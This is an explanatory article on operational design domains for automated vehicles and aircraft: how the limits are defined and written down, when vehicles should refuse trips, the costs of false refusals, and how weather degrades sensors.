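# Operational design domains: when automated vehicles and aircraft should refuse to operate

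## What an operational design domain is and why a vehicle should refuse to leave it

Waymo paused its driverless robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area at 4 a.m. on the Monday before Thanksgiving in 2026 because heavy rain and flooding were forecast, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. The company did not say when service would resume.

A closure of this kind reflects a judgment about the conditions in which the cars can drive safely. An automated vehicle's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions that engineers designed it for, including the type of road, the weather, the speed of traffic and the time of day. No automated car, truck, drone or aircraft works in all conditions, so each needs an ODD and a way to refuse a trip that would take it outside that domain.

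### The definition, and who has to respond

The usual definition of an ODD comes from the engineering association SAE International. Its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. One example in the standard is a driverless vehicle that works only on a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. A feature has a single ODD, however many variables it includes, and all of them must meet their criteria at the same time. If a trip requires 30 mph, the military vehicle is outside its ODD even at noon on the base.

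The manufacturer sets the ODD's boundary and may base it on revenue or risk management as well as technical ability, so a refusal at the boundary is not always a sign of danger. BSI (2023), the British standards body, uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions a system may meet where it is deployed. Some of those conditions may lie outside the ODD, which is why refusals are necessary.

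SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, which determine who must act when conditions leave the ODD. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road throughout and decides whether the feature suits the conditions. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which do the whole driving task while engaged. A Level 3 system must recognize that a limit is near and issue a request to intervene. It then keeps driving for at least several seconds to give the "fallback-ready user", a person who has stayed ready for the request, time to take over. A Level 4 system performs the fallback itself, without needing anyone to take over. It responds to an ODD exit or failure by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. Level 5 has no ODD, but even a Level 5 car would pull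 over and wait in conditions no human driver could manage, such as a white-out or glare ice.

Refusal is thus part of the definition of Levels 3 and 4, whose features are supposed to monitor their own ODD limits and prevent engagement outside them. But the standard imposes no requirements, and it assigns levels by the manufacturer's design intent. A Level 4 label therefore means that the manufacturer intended the car to refuse, and testing is needed to establish whether it does. Some of the vocabulary may change, since ISO has marked its technically equivalent edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision.

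### What the ODD leaves out

In SAE International's scheme, the ODD covers conditions outside the vehicle, such as rain, so it leaves out some things that could make a trip unsafe. A radar unit that stops working is classed as a "system failure", a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. The ODD definition also doesn't mention fuel, battery charge or overdue maintenance.

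Before a vehicle sets off without a driver, a dispatcher verifies its "operational readiness" and then engages the automated driving system. SAE International's standard lists this task among fleet operations, next to repair and maintenance, and allows an operator to divide it among several people or organizations. The standard doesn't specify what readiness requires, such as a minimum charge or which sensors must work, so those rules have to come from elsewhere.

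| Level | Before the trip | When conditions leave the ODD | After a system failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Driver decides whether to engage the feature | Driver responds | Driver responds |
| 3 | Driver verifies readiness; ADS blocks engagement outside its ODD | Fallback-ready user responds to a request from the ADS | Fallback-ready user responds, with or without a request |
| 4 | Driver or dispatcher verifies readiness; ADS blocks engagement outside its ODD | ADS responds | ADS responds |
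| 5 | Driver or dispatcher verifies readiness | No ODD to leave | ADS responds |

Other writers use the term more loosely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) derives the ODD from descriptions of both the environment and the system, and lists blurred cameras beside unexpectedly heavy fog as causes of the same problem. There is a practical reason to group them, since a degraded lens and a foggy street can give perception software much the same image. Here, "operating limits" means the ODD together with limits on fuel or charge, sensor health and maintenance.

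### The case for refusing

Before a driverless vehicle carries passengers, its developer assembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence covers only some conditions. Hodge and colleagues write that developers make their safety claims with respect to the defined ODD, and that nobody can assume the guarantees hold outside it. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* therefore treats a safety case as incomplete until it also ensures that the system will not exit its ODD. Monkhouse, Price and colleagues, writing for the automotive consortium MISRA, propose building the argument on a state machine that tracks whether the automated driving feature is active and whether conditions are inside the ODD. Refusal is meant to prevent the feature from being active when conditions are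 outside the ODD.

None of this shows that leaving the ODD is dangerous. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a system may perform worse outside the boundary without causing any safety problem. The size of the drop can also vary widely. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five object detectors, the software that finds cars and people in camera images, only on clear daytime scenes, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. A standard accuracy score fell by 3% or less in fog and by 50% to 63% at night. The night figures probably overstate the drop for a commercial vehicle, because its developers would also train it on night images, and because the training and test images came from different collections that differ in more than the weather. Still,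 fog and darkness were equally new to these detectors, and someone who knew only that could not have predicted which would barely reduce their accuracy.

A vehicle might in principle detect the difference while driving, using the confidence scores its software attaches to its outputs. That requires the scores to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of detections with a score of 80% should be correct. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large benchmark of uncertainty estimates on data that had shifted away from the training data. Calibration degraded significantly for several popular methods, according to the summary in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026). The benchmark used general classification tasks, not driving.

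For driving, Mahin and colleagues found more mixed results when they measured the average gap between detectors' confidence and their correctness. For a detector called DETR, the gap grew from 44 percentage points in clear weather to 58 at night, and for another, Faster R-CNN, it grew from 20 points to 28 in rain. For three detectors of the YOLO family, it stayed below 3 points in all conditions and was slightly smaller in bad weather than in good. So the common claim that these systems estimate risk least accurately where they have least experience does not hold for every detector, at least by this measure.

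However, the measure counts only the objects that a detector reports. At night the smallest YOLO model had a calibration gap of just 1.4 points, but it found only about 5 of the 57 buses in the test images. The buses it missed had no confidence scores, so they did not affect the gap. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, note that a detector gives no signal at run time when it misses an object. They set a detector's confidence threshold, the score below which the software discards a detection, so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects on clear days. At night the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. Separate thresholds for night conditions brought misses back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. They also work only if another part of the system has already identified the conditions, which can be difficult. The paper's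 camera-only weather estimators failed to isolate fog.

A human driver covers part of this gap in an ordinary car. Even at Level 3, SAE International expects the fallback-ready user to notice an evident failure, such as a broken suspension component, that the ADS may not be monitoring. At Level 4 the people on board are passengers with no such duty, and the car may be empty, so an exit from the ODD can go unnoticed until something else breaks. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a system that has left its ODD undetected and can still drive normally but can no longer carry out a safe stop. If a fault then occurs, whether the vehicle can stop safely may depend on luck.

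A vehicle should refuse to operate outside its limits mostly because nobody knows whether it is safe there. It may be, but the developer has no evidence of that, the vehicle's own signals are a poor guide, and no driver is present to catch a mistake.

### The decision rule, and why fixed limits often replace it

The rule that follows from this is simple to state: operate only if the expected harm of operating is below the expected harm of the best available alternative. Writing *c* for the conditions and *H* for expected harm (the probability of each bad outcome times its severity, added up), the vehicle should go only if

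*H*(operate | *c*) < min *H*(alternative | *c*),

where the alternatives before a trip include waiting, traveling some other way and staying home. SAE International comes near to this rule in its discussion of fallback, where it allows for a strategy that considers the relative risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place.

Taylor and colleagues derive a version of the same rule for single detections. Let λ be the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If a detection has probability *p* of being real, keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and discarding it has an expected loss of λ*p*, so the software should keep it whenever *p* is at least 1/(1 + λ). The same algebra applies to trips. Suppose a trip that ends in harm is *L* times as bad as a false refusal, which is refusing a trip that would have been safe enough. If *p* is now the probability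 of harm, going has an expected loss of *pL* and refusing has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so refusing is better once *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *L*). If *L* is 999, the vehicle should refuse any trip with a risk of harm above one in a thousand.

That number shows why applying the rule afresh on every trip is unattractive. The vehicle would have to distinguish a risk of one in two thousand from a risk of one in five hundred, in weather it has rarely encountered. The smallest YOLO detector's calibration gap at night was among the best results in that comparison, yet it is fourteen times the threshold. This gives only a rough idea of the precision required, because the gap is measured over detections and the threshold applies to trips.

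A fixed limit, such as no departures above a certain forecast wind speed, lets engineers do the estimating once, in advance, with test data and time for others to check the work. Instruments and forecasts that do not depend on the perception software can then show whether conditions are within the limit, and an investigator can determine afterward whether the vehicle complied. Before a paying customer is waiting, the operator can also decide who, if anyone, may waive the limit.

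There is also a statistical reason. The software's risk estimates err in both directions, but trips whose risk it underestimates are more likely to pass the test, so the accepted trips are more dangerous on average than estimated. This bias is much smaller when the limit is on a quantity that instruments measure well.

Fixed limits are blunt and can be too loose or too strict. According to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*, an empty Waymo car in Atlanta stopped in deep water in May 2026 before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, so a limit tied to official warnings would have let it go; two days later, the company paused service across Texas based on a forecast alone. A vehicle may also be unprepared for something within its ODD. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that belongs to the ODD but appears in too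 few training images for the software to learn it. Some of the bluntness is avoidable because a limit need not be all-or-nothing. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews work on vehicles that reduce their capability as they approach a limit, and concludes that "operational" and "non-operational" are too crude to describe a vehicle after a fault.

### What a false refusal costs

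Refusals can also do harm. If a robotaxi turns a rider away, the rider may get into a car with a worse driver, and someone who has to leave a flooding neighborhood may have no other car. Waymo sent a human driver to take a rider home after floodwater stopped her robotaxi in Atlanta, WSB-TV reported in *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026). A Waymo spokesperson acknowledged in AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) that riders count on the service to get around. One objection to refusals is that if automated cars are on average safer than human drivers, every refusal pushes people toward the more dangerous option, and does so in bad weather.

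The decision rule already has a place for these harms, on the side of the alternatives. The dispute is about their size, and there the objection tends to assume that everyone who loses a robotaxi ride takes another car. Many do not. In the week of the Thanksgiving storms San Francisco's mayor was urging residents to avoid unnecessary travel, and Waymo gave clear roads for emergency crews as one reason for its pause, the Los Angeles Times reported. Suppose half of the refused riders stay home and half go by human-driven car. The refusal then reduces crash harm unless the robotaxi is less than half as dangerous as the human driver in that weather. (This leaves out the value of the trips that nobody made, which for a hospital visit could outweigh the rest.)

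The comparison must also be specific to the storm in question, because an average over all weather comes mostly from conditions in which nobody proposes that the vehicle refuse to operate. The same newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo vehicles caused no injuries. That finding describes the severity of the incidents, but it doesn't give a rate per mile, let alone a rate on flooded streets.

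Unlike individual drivers, robotaxis in one fleet share their software, so a weakness in it can appear in many cars within the same hour. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dead traffic signals. The cars also sent a burst of confirmation requests to the company's remote staff, creating a backlog that added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Each trip might have seemed acceptably safe when assessed alone, but running them all at once caused problems that a limit on the whole fleet is better suited to prevent.

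The reply is less convincing for real emergencies. If people depend on a fleet to evacuate, staying put may be worse than a risky ride, and the rule would then favor going. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith repeats a call he made with Matt Wansley for emergency planning that accounts for mass dependence on automated vehicles, lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff, and that involves local officials as well as developers. That seems better than having each car relax its own limits during a disaster, when its estimates are least reliable. Still, refusals do more harm in a city where robotaxis have displaced most other transport, so such a city needs either wider limits, with the evidence to support them, or another way of moving people.

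### Refusing to start and stopping on the way

The case for refusal is clearest before a trip begins, when the car is already safely parked and the rider can still choose another way to travel. Once the trip is under way, the car has to refuse somewhere in traffic. Five days before the Thanksgiving-week closure, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. during a storm. CBS News, in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, reported that one car blocked a flooded intersection that day and another was disabled on a flooded boulevard. A third sat in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that during the 2025 power outage, some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

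The same decision rule therefore leads to different decisions at the curb and in a live lane. For a moving car, the least harmful choice may be to continue a little way beyond the ODD to reach a shoulder, and SAE International accepts that an ADS may operate temporarily outside its ODD during fallback. It also doesn't count some brief changes, such as a short stretch of faded lane markings, as leaving the ODD. A car that has not set off doesn't need this leeway, so the limit for starting should be tighter than the limit for stopping. The pre-departure check has to cover the conditions expected over the whole trip, including the wait for a safe place to stop if the forecast is wrong.

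## How the limits are written down

A pre-departure check can compare a trip with the ODD only if the ODD is written as conditions that are either true or false. "City driving in good weather" is too vague, because two engineers could interpret it differently and software could not evaluate it. A usable specification needs an agreed list of attributes, a measurable value for each one, and rules for combining them.

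### A shared list of attributes

BSI drew up an early list for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in *PAS 1883* (2020). The list informed an international standard, ISO 34503, which ISO published in August 2023 as *Road Vehicles* (2023). BSI has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a guide to applying the ISO standard, according to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025).

*Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft that ISO circulated for comment, sorts the attributes into three classes. The limits in the right-hand column below are examples, and a manufacturer would choose its own.

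| Class | Some attributes in the ISO draft | A limit that software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Road type and geometry, lanes, signs, surface, junctions, temporary structures | Lane at least 2.7 m wide |
| Environmental conditions | Air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, airborne particles, illumination, connectivity | Rainfall below 2.5 mm/h |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users, the vehicle itself | Own speed at most 70 km/h |

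The attributes form a hierarchy, and under the draft a developer who names a broad attribute accepts everything beneath it. An ODD that includes "rainfall" without further detail therefore includes cloudbursts. If the vehicle can handle only light rain, which the draft puts below 2.5 mm/h, the developer has to specify light rain in the ODD.

Comparing two vehicles by the full set of ISO attributes is laborious, so *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024) condenses them into a short code. The entry `US | * | H+ | NR | v3 | none` describes a system for American highways, including construction sites, in any mix of traffic, by day or night, on dry or wet roads without ice, snow or fog, at less than 60 km/h. A vehicle could not use the code to decide whether to set off, because the letter for wet conditions covers every intensity of rain.

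### Why "heavy rain" fails as a limit

ISO's draft requires an objective measurement for every attribute. Without one, a term like "heavy rain" is ambiguous. *Huayu* (2025), a study of rainfall estimates from satellite images, counts 6 mm/h or more as heavy. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's figure is 7 mm/h, and a Finnish road-weather data service uses 7.6 mm/h, according to *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025). In *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019), a computer vision paper, heavy rain starts at 50 mm/h and 10 mm/h is moderate. A vehicle required to avoid "heavy rain" would stay parked at 10 mm/h under the first three definitions and drive under the fourth.

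A rainfall limit needs to specify an averaging period, because the measured rate depends on it. According to the same vision paper, rates above 200 mm/h outside the tropics usually last only a few minutes. Five minutes at 200 mm/h in an otherwise dry hour averages about 17 mm/h, so a vehicle limited to an hourly average of 20 mm/h could drive through the burst without breaking its rule.

Whether a vehicle is within a rainfall limit can also depend on where the rain is measured. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) used artificial rain on an outdoor test track at a nominal 10 mm/h. Wind spread the rain unevenly, so its intensity varied between 8 and 14 mm/h over the main stretch and fell below 2 mm/h beyond 80 m. A vehicle with a limit of 12 mm/h would have been within its ODD at some points on this short piece of track and outside it at others.

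A complete rain limit needs an amount, an averaging period and a place, such as "below 5 mm/h, averaged over one minute, at the vehicle". ISO's draft allows such qualifiers and mentions an ODD that permits up to two minutes of heavy rain. The scope of BSI's revised guide, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall over space and time.

### Allowed lists and forbidden lists

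An ODD's author must also decide how to treat conditions that the ODD doesn't mention. A list of allowed conditions excludes them, while a list of forbidden conditions permits them. ASAM, an association that develops data standards for vehicle development and testing, discusses this choice in its concept paper for a format called OpenODD, which it published in February 2022 (eMove360, 2022). It calls the first kind of list "restrictive" and the second "permissive".

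If an ODD is left blank, an allowed list permits no driving anywhere, while a forbidden list permits every condition in the taxonomy. ASAM gives the example of lane width. If a forbidden list doesn't mention it, the ODD permits lanes 1.5 m wide, which are probably too narrow for a vehicle of ordinary size.

*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) includes an example with a similar gap. Its ODD for a parking assistant rules out spaces on the shoulder, or partly in the vehicle's lane, if the surface has a puddle or a covering of snow. It doesn't list ice, so the rules would permit parking on an icy shoulder. The example is a small demonstration, not a product's ODD, but any list of forbidden conditions will omit hazards its author didn't think of.

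ASAM takes its main argument for allowed lists from Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021). Any taxonomy will omit some real conditions. An allowed list clearly places them outside the ODD, while a forbidden list leaves their status unclear. Excluding them fits SAE International's definition, since a system cannot have been specifically designed for a condition nobody foresaw. ASAM recommends an allowed list as the default, which can contain exceptions, as in "rural roads except motorways". It accepts that a forbidden list can be useful for a very broad ODD, where listing everything allowed would take longer.

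Allowed lists are also safer when the taxonomy changes. If a new edition adds an entry for hail, hail stays outside an ODD written as an allowed list until somebody adds it, but is immediately permitted under a forbidden list. Connected Places Catapult proposes tying each ODD to a single version of the language, with a migration step that makes any change of meaning clear to the user.

Still, an allowed list only defines the ODD. It doesn't detect when the vehicle is outside it. Suppose firefighting foam covers a street and the taxonomy has no entry for foam. The vehicle is outside its ODD because foam isn't on the list, but the software checks speed, rain and visibility, finds all three within limits, and classifies the vehicle as inside. The vehicle will refuse to drive only if some other function detects that the scene is unfamiliar. Such a function also causes more false refusals, because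 most unfamiliar things are harmless.

### A small ODD, evaluated twice

Let *v* be the vehicle's speed, *r* the rainfall averaged over one minute, and *d* the visibility. A small ODD might consist of four rules, all of which must be true (the figures are only illustrative, and a real visibility limit would depend on stopping distance):

1. *v* ≤ 65 km/h
2. *r* < 8 mm/h
3. *d* > 150 m
4. *r* < 2.5 mm/h OR *v* ≤ 45 km/h

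Rule 4 amounts to a conditional limit. If rainfall reaches 2.5 mm/h, the vehicle may go no faster than 45 km/h. A vehicle traveling at 60 km/h with 400 m of visibility would therefore comply with Rule 4 in drizzle but break it in steady rain of 2.5 mm/h or more.

| Rule | Drizzle (1 mm/h) | Steady rain (4 mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Speed | True | True |
| 2. Rainfall | True | True |
| 3. Visibility | True | True |
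| 4. Speed in rain | True | False |
| Inside the ODD? | Yes | No |

In steady rain, the vehicle is outside its ODD even though each attribute is within its own limit. ISO's draft has a similar example, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. Such rules are necessary because attributes interact. Rain can lengthen a vehicle's stopping distance and shorten the distance at which its sensors detect a pedestrian, and both effects matter less at low speed.

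The remedy also differs from rule to rule. A vehicle that breaks rule 4 can return to its ODD by slowing to 45 km/h, but it can do nothing about rule 2. If steady rain is forecast, the check before departure would have to establish whether the vehicle can reasonably drive the whole route at the lower speed. It probably can on city streets but may not be able to on a fast highway, in which case it should refuse the trip or choose another road.

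Interactions also cause trouble when engineers combine ODDs. ASAM describes one ODD for highways at up to 130 km/h in sunshine, and another for urban roads at up to 50 km/h in sunshine or rain. Merging them attribute by attribute would produce an ODD that covers both road types, in sunshine or rain, at up to 130 km/h. This would permit highway driving in the rain, which neither original ODD allowed. ASAM's combined version avoids this by allowing rain only on urban roads and keeping a separate speed range for each type of road.

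### Files that software can check

ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD on April 3, 2025. OpenODD lets developers write an ODD in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), in a spreadsheet, or in the language that ASAM already uses for test scenarios, and translate it from one format to another. The files contain rules that include or exclude conditions. An example, in one of the two styles of notation from the earlier concept paper, is `SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain`.

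Once two ODDs are in the same format, software can compare them. In ASAM's example, a city describes what vehicles will meet on its streets, in effect a target operational domain, and a manufacturer describes what its vehicle can handle. The city expects dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow. The vehicle can handle medium traffic, sunshine and rain, but not cyclists. The comparison finds four gaps, and ASAM concludes that the vehicle is not allowed to drive itself there. Software can't simply compare the numbers for speed, however. The vehicle's top speed is 50 km/h and the city's traffic moves at up to 60 km/h, but this is not a gap as long as the vehicle can cope with faster traffic around it.

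Checks can also catch mistakes in the ODD itself. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, wrote the ISO taxonomy as templates in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. A template defines the permitted values, and the developer fills it in for a particular system. Lane width, for example, must be between 2.7 and 3.2 m and defaults to 2.7 m. The direction of travel has no default, so the developer must choose left or right. When the researchers entered a speed limit of 31 in a template with a maximum of 30, Pkl reported the violated constraint and produced no file.

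That check shows that the ODD is consistent with its template, but not whether 30 is a safe limit. Defaults are also risky, because a value that nobody looked at becomes part of the ODD. Skoglund and colleagues recommend setting safety-critical values explicitly. By their own assessment, the approach fully meets five of their eight criteria and partly meets the other three: human readability, tracing requirements, and linking the ODD to tests.

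Their template also stores the speed limit as a bare number. This may be harmless within one team but is risky in a file that others will use. ASAM's concept paper interprets a value without a unit as being in SI units, so a developer who typed 65 and meant kilometers per hour would have set a limit of 65 meters per second, or 234 km/h. The same paper lists a compulsory unit among its requirements for the language.

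Rafie and colleagues' tool, VeriODD, translates an ODD from YAML into formulas in formal logic. It passes these to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. The solver can check the ODD itself for contradictions, such as a pair of rules that no situation could satisfy, or check whether the present situation fits the ODD. In the parking example, a 13 m space on a curve, on a snow-covered shoulder, fails because the ODD excludes the combination of snow and shoulder. The ODD allows snow elsewhere and dry shoulders, and the space's length and the curve meet the requirements. The researchers checked up to 5,000 situations against ODDs with 6 and 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

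### Attributes that no sensor can measure

This kind of query is unreliable when a reading is missing. If the parking system cannot identify the ground surface and leaves it out of the description, the formulas can still all be true, because a dry surface would satisfy them, and the solver reports a fit. For safety, the query must instead check whether any value consistent with the readings could put the vehicle outside its ODD. On the snowy shoulder the answer would be yes, and the vehicle should look for another space.

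Under this stricter query, a vehicle would refuse every trip on which an attribute it can never measure might matter. Under the looser query, the limit on that attribute would have no effect. Either way, the vehicle would not enforce the limit as intended. One of ASAM's examples defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm/h with droplets over 1 mm across. A vehicle that can measure the rate of rainfall but not droplet size cannot tell whether rain of 6 mm/h is heavy by this definition.

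ISO's draft requires developers to define attributes so that the ADS can keep track of them and detect an approaching boundary in time to respond. But the published standard's scope excludes monitoring requirements, so developers have to work out the method themselves. When a vehicle can't measure an attribute directly, they can substitute something it can measure. For instance, they can treat any temperature near freezing as a sign of possible ice, though the vehicle will then refuse many trips on dry roads. They can also get the value from outside the vehicle, from a weather service or a person; the draft allows a safety operator or dispatcher to monitor the ODD during trials. Or they can tighten another limit, such as speed, until variation in the unmeasured attribute is no longer dangerous.

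### What the lists leave out

All of this assumes that the list includes the important attributes. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) argue that typical lists are much too short, and that validating a self-driving car takes far more than geo-fencing, or confining it to a mapped area. They start from a description by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, which names roadway types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". In their experience with autonomous vehicle projects, the "other" category is extensive and hard to fill in without having worked on such projects.

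Koopman and Fratrik add physical factors such as glare, electromagnetic interference, vibration and the camber of the road. Much of what they add is not physical, including local driving customs, how road users negotiate with one another, traffic signs that vary between countries (some places have blue stop signs), the bandwidth and delay of communications, the age of the map, and temporary rules such as those for a hurricane evacuation. They also want developers to state which rare things, such as toll booths and police stops, the vehicle must still handle. The University of York's safety guidance, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, lists infrastructure and communications as the notable additions. ISO's later draft has headings for connectivity and temporary road structures, but none for the age of the map or for local customs.

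The ODD is one of four lists in the paper. The others cover objects and events, the vehicle's own maneuvers, and faults and limitations. The last of these includes bald tires, an overloaded vehicle, a depleted battery and an empty reservoir of sensor-cleaning fluid. SAE International's definition of the ODD leaves out conditions like these. Koopman and Fratrik want developers to consider the four lists together and, for every combination, either show that the vehicle handles it or declare it out of bounds.

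Nobody can work through the combinations of conditions one at a time. Twenty attributes with three possible values each give about 3.5 billion combinations, and choosing which to test is a large subject of its own. Unlikely combinations still matter because, as Koopman and Fratrik point out, some vehicle in a large fleet will often meet one. A combination that occurs once in 10 million miles will occur about every five weeks in a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week.

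The lists come from the experience of two specialists, who call them "almost certainly incomplete". The paper makes a good case that short lists miss things, but a weaker one for any particular entry. It has no data on how often each omission leads to a crash, so it offers developers little help in deciding what to add first.

### Deriving the limits from data

Recorded operations may fill some of the gaps in what experts can list. Aviation researchers have worked on this for several years. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) shows how to divide an aircraft's operating domain among its subsystems, so that each machine learning component has its own ODD. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a way to calculate an ODD's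 boundary directly from records.

One method represents each recorded situation as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Engineers label the points as inside or outside the ODD, set some of the inside points aside for later, and remove near-duplicates from the rest. Each remaining inside point becomes an "anchor", with a score that is 1 at the anchor and falls toward 0 with distance along a bell-shaped curve. The curve is wide where anchors are close together and narrow around an isolated one, so a single odd record adds little unexplored space to the ODD.

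For a new situation *x*, the method combines the scores *a*₁(*x*), *a*₂(*x*) and so on from all *N* anchors:

*A*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *a*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *a*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *a*ₙ(*x*)), with *n* = *N*.

If two anchors contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others contribute nothing, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The situation counts as inside the ODD if *A*(*x*) reaches a threshold. If a point that engineers labeled as outside scores too high, the method repeatedly narrows the curve that contributes most until the score is low enough. Finally, it uses the points set aside at the start to pick a threshold that wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of situations like those in the records.

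Christensen and colleagues tested this on two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal maneuvers, whose true ODDs they knew. They used 622,110 anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, with a million test points for each. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the known ODD, compared with 79% and 74% of all test points. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of familiar situations, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical system's ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's. It wrongly refused the rest, which the researchers attribute to large parts of the ODD being missing from the records.

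The method did much better than a simpler boundary, the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every data point. In a separate test on the vertical system, the researchers cut a region out of the ODD and checked how often each method wrongly accepted points from it. The hull accepted 54.7% of them, while the new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once it had examples of forbidden points from the region. A handwritten ODD that gives each attribute its own range, with no conditional rules, would have accepted at least as many forbidden points as the hull, because it is a box, and a box around a set of points always contains their hull.

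The results were worse where data were sparse. On an artificial ODD with five attributes and few data points, the default settings at one fixed threshold produced a region that overlapped the true one by less than 3%. ODDs for road vehicles have many more attributes. The researchers also drew their test points from the same processes as their anchors, and have not examined the effects of wrong labels or of conditions that shift after deployment.

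They acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that the method finds the conditions in which a system has operated, and these may not be safe. If a fleet has driven through shallow floodwater ten times without mishap and nobody has labeled those trips as outside the ODD, the method will include floodwater in the ODD. An expert can forbid floodwater without any records of driving through it. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, describe operating domains as based on human understanding of variations and expected limitations, and that understanding extends to dangers that have not yet happened. Expert rules are also much easier to review. A dispatcher can read the four rules above in a minute but could not interpret 622,110 anchors, and ISO's draft requires an ODD that the driver or dispatcher can understand.

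However, experts are poor at guessing how a dozen attributes interact, and records help most with this. It seems sensible to let experts set the outer limits and to use data to exclude unfamiliar conditions within them. A vehicle would then have to pass both tests, and the data could not widen the ODD without someone's approval. Christensen and colleagues likewise present their method as a support for expert judgment, not a replacement. The operator would have to choose how many false refusals to accept. A 10% allowance would be expensive for a taxi service, since up to one familiar situation in ten would count as an ODD exit, but a smaller allowance means a lower threshold, which lets in more conditions that the vehicle has never met.

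## Weather limits

To set limits on rainfall and visibility, engineers need to know how far ahead the vehicle can detect an obstacle in given weather and how much distance it needs to stop. Weather can change during a trip, so an operator has to forecast it as well as measure it.

### What weather does to sensors

Most automated vehicles combine cameras with radar, which sends out radio waves and times the echoes, and lidar, which does the same with pulses of laser light. Fog affects each of them differently. Meteorologists define visibility by how quickly the air dims a beam of light: over a distance equal to the visibility *V*, 95% of the light disappears. The share that survives a distance *R* is therefore

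share = 0.05^(*R*/*V*).

Fog reduces an object's contrast with its background, as seen by a camera, by this factor. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo is reduced by the square of the factor. If visibility is 150 m, as in the earlier example, an object 100 m away keeps 14% of its contrast, and its lidar echo has 1.8% of its clear-air strength. At 150 m the figures are 5% and 0.25%. A rule that requires 150 m of visibility therefore doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will detect anything at 150 m.

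Mahin and colleagues measured a small drop in detection accuracy in fog, which suggests that detection software tolerates some loss of contrast. But an engineer can't use that result to set a weather limit without also knowing how thick the fog was and how far away the objects were.

Radar does better in fog and rain. Automotive radar waves are about 4 mm long, so they pass almost unaffected through fog droplets, which are around a hundredth of a millimeter across. Raindrops are closer in size to the waves and weaken them more. The International Telecommunication Union's standard formula gives a loss of roughly 11 decibels per kilometer in rain of 25 mm/h, well above most definitions of heavy rain. For an object 100 m away, that removes about 40% of the echo's power. Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, moving the object 12% closer would make up for the loss.

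Radar usually gives a coarser picture than cameras or lidar. It may detect a stationary object without showing clearly whether the object is a stalled car in the lane or a sign beside it. A vehicle whose cameras and lidar have failed in fog may therefore be unable to drive safely even if its radar still works.

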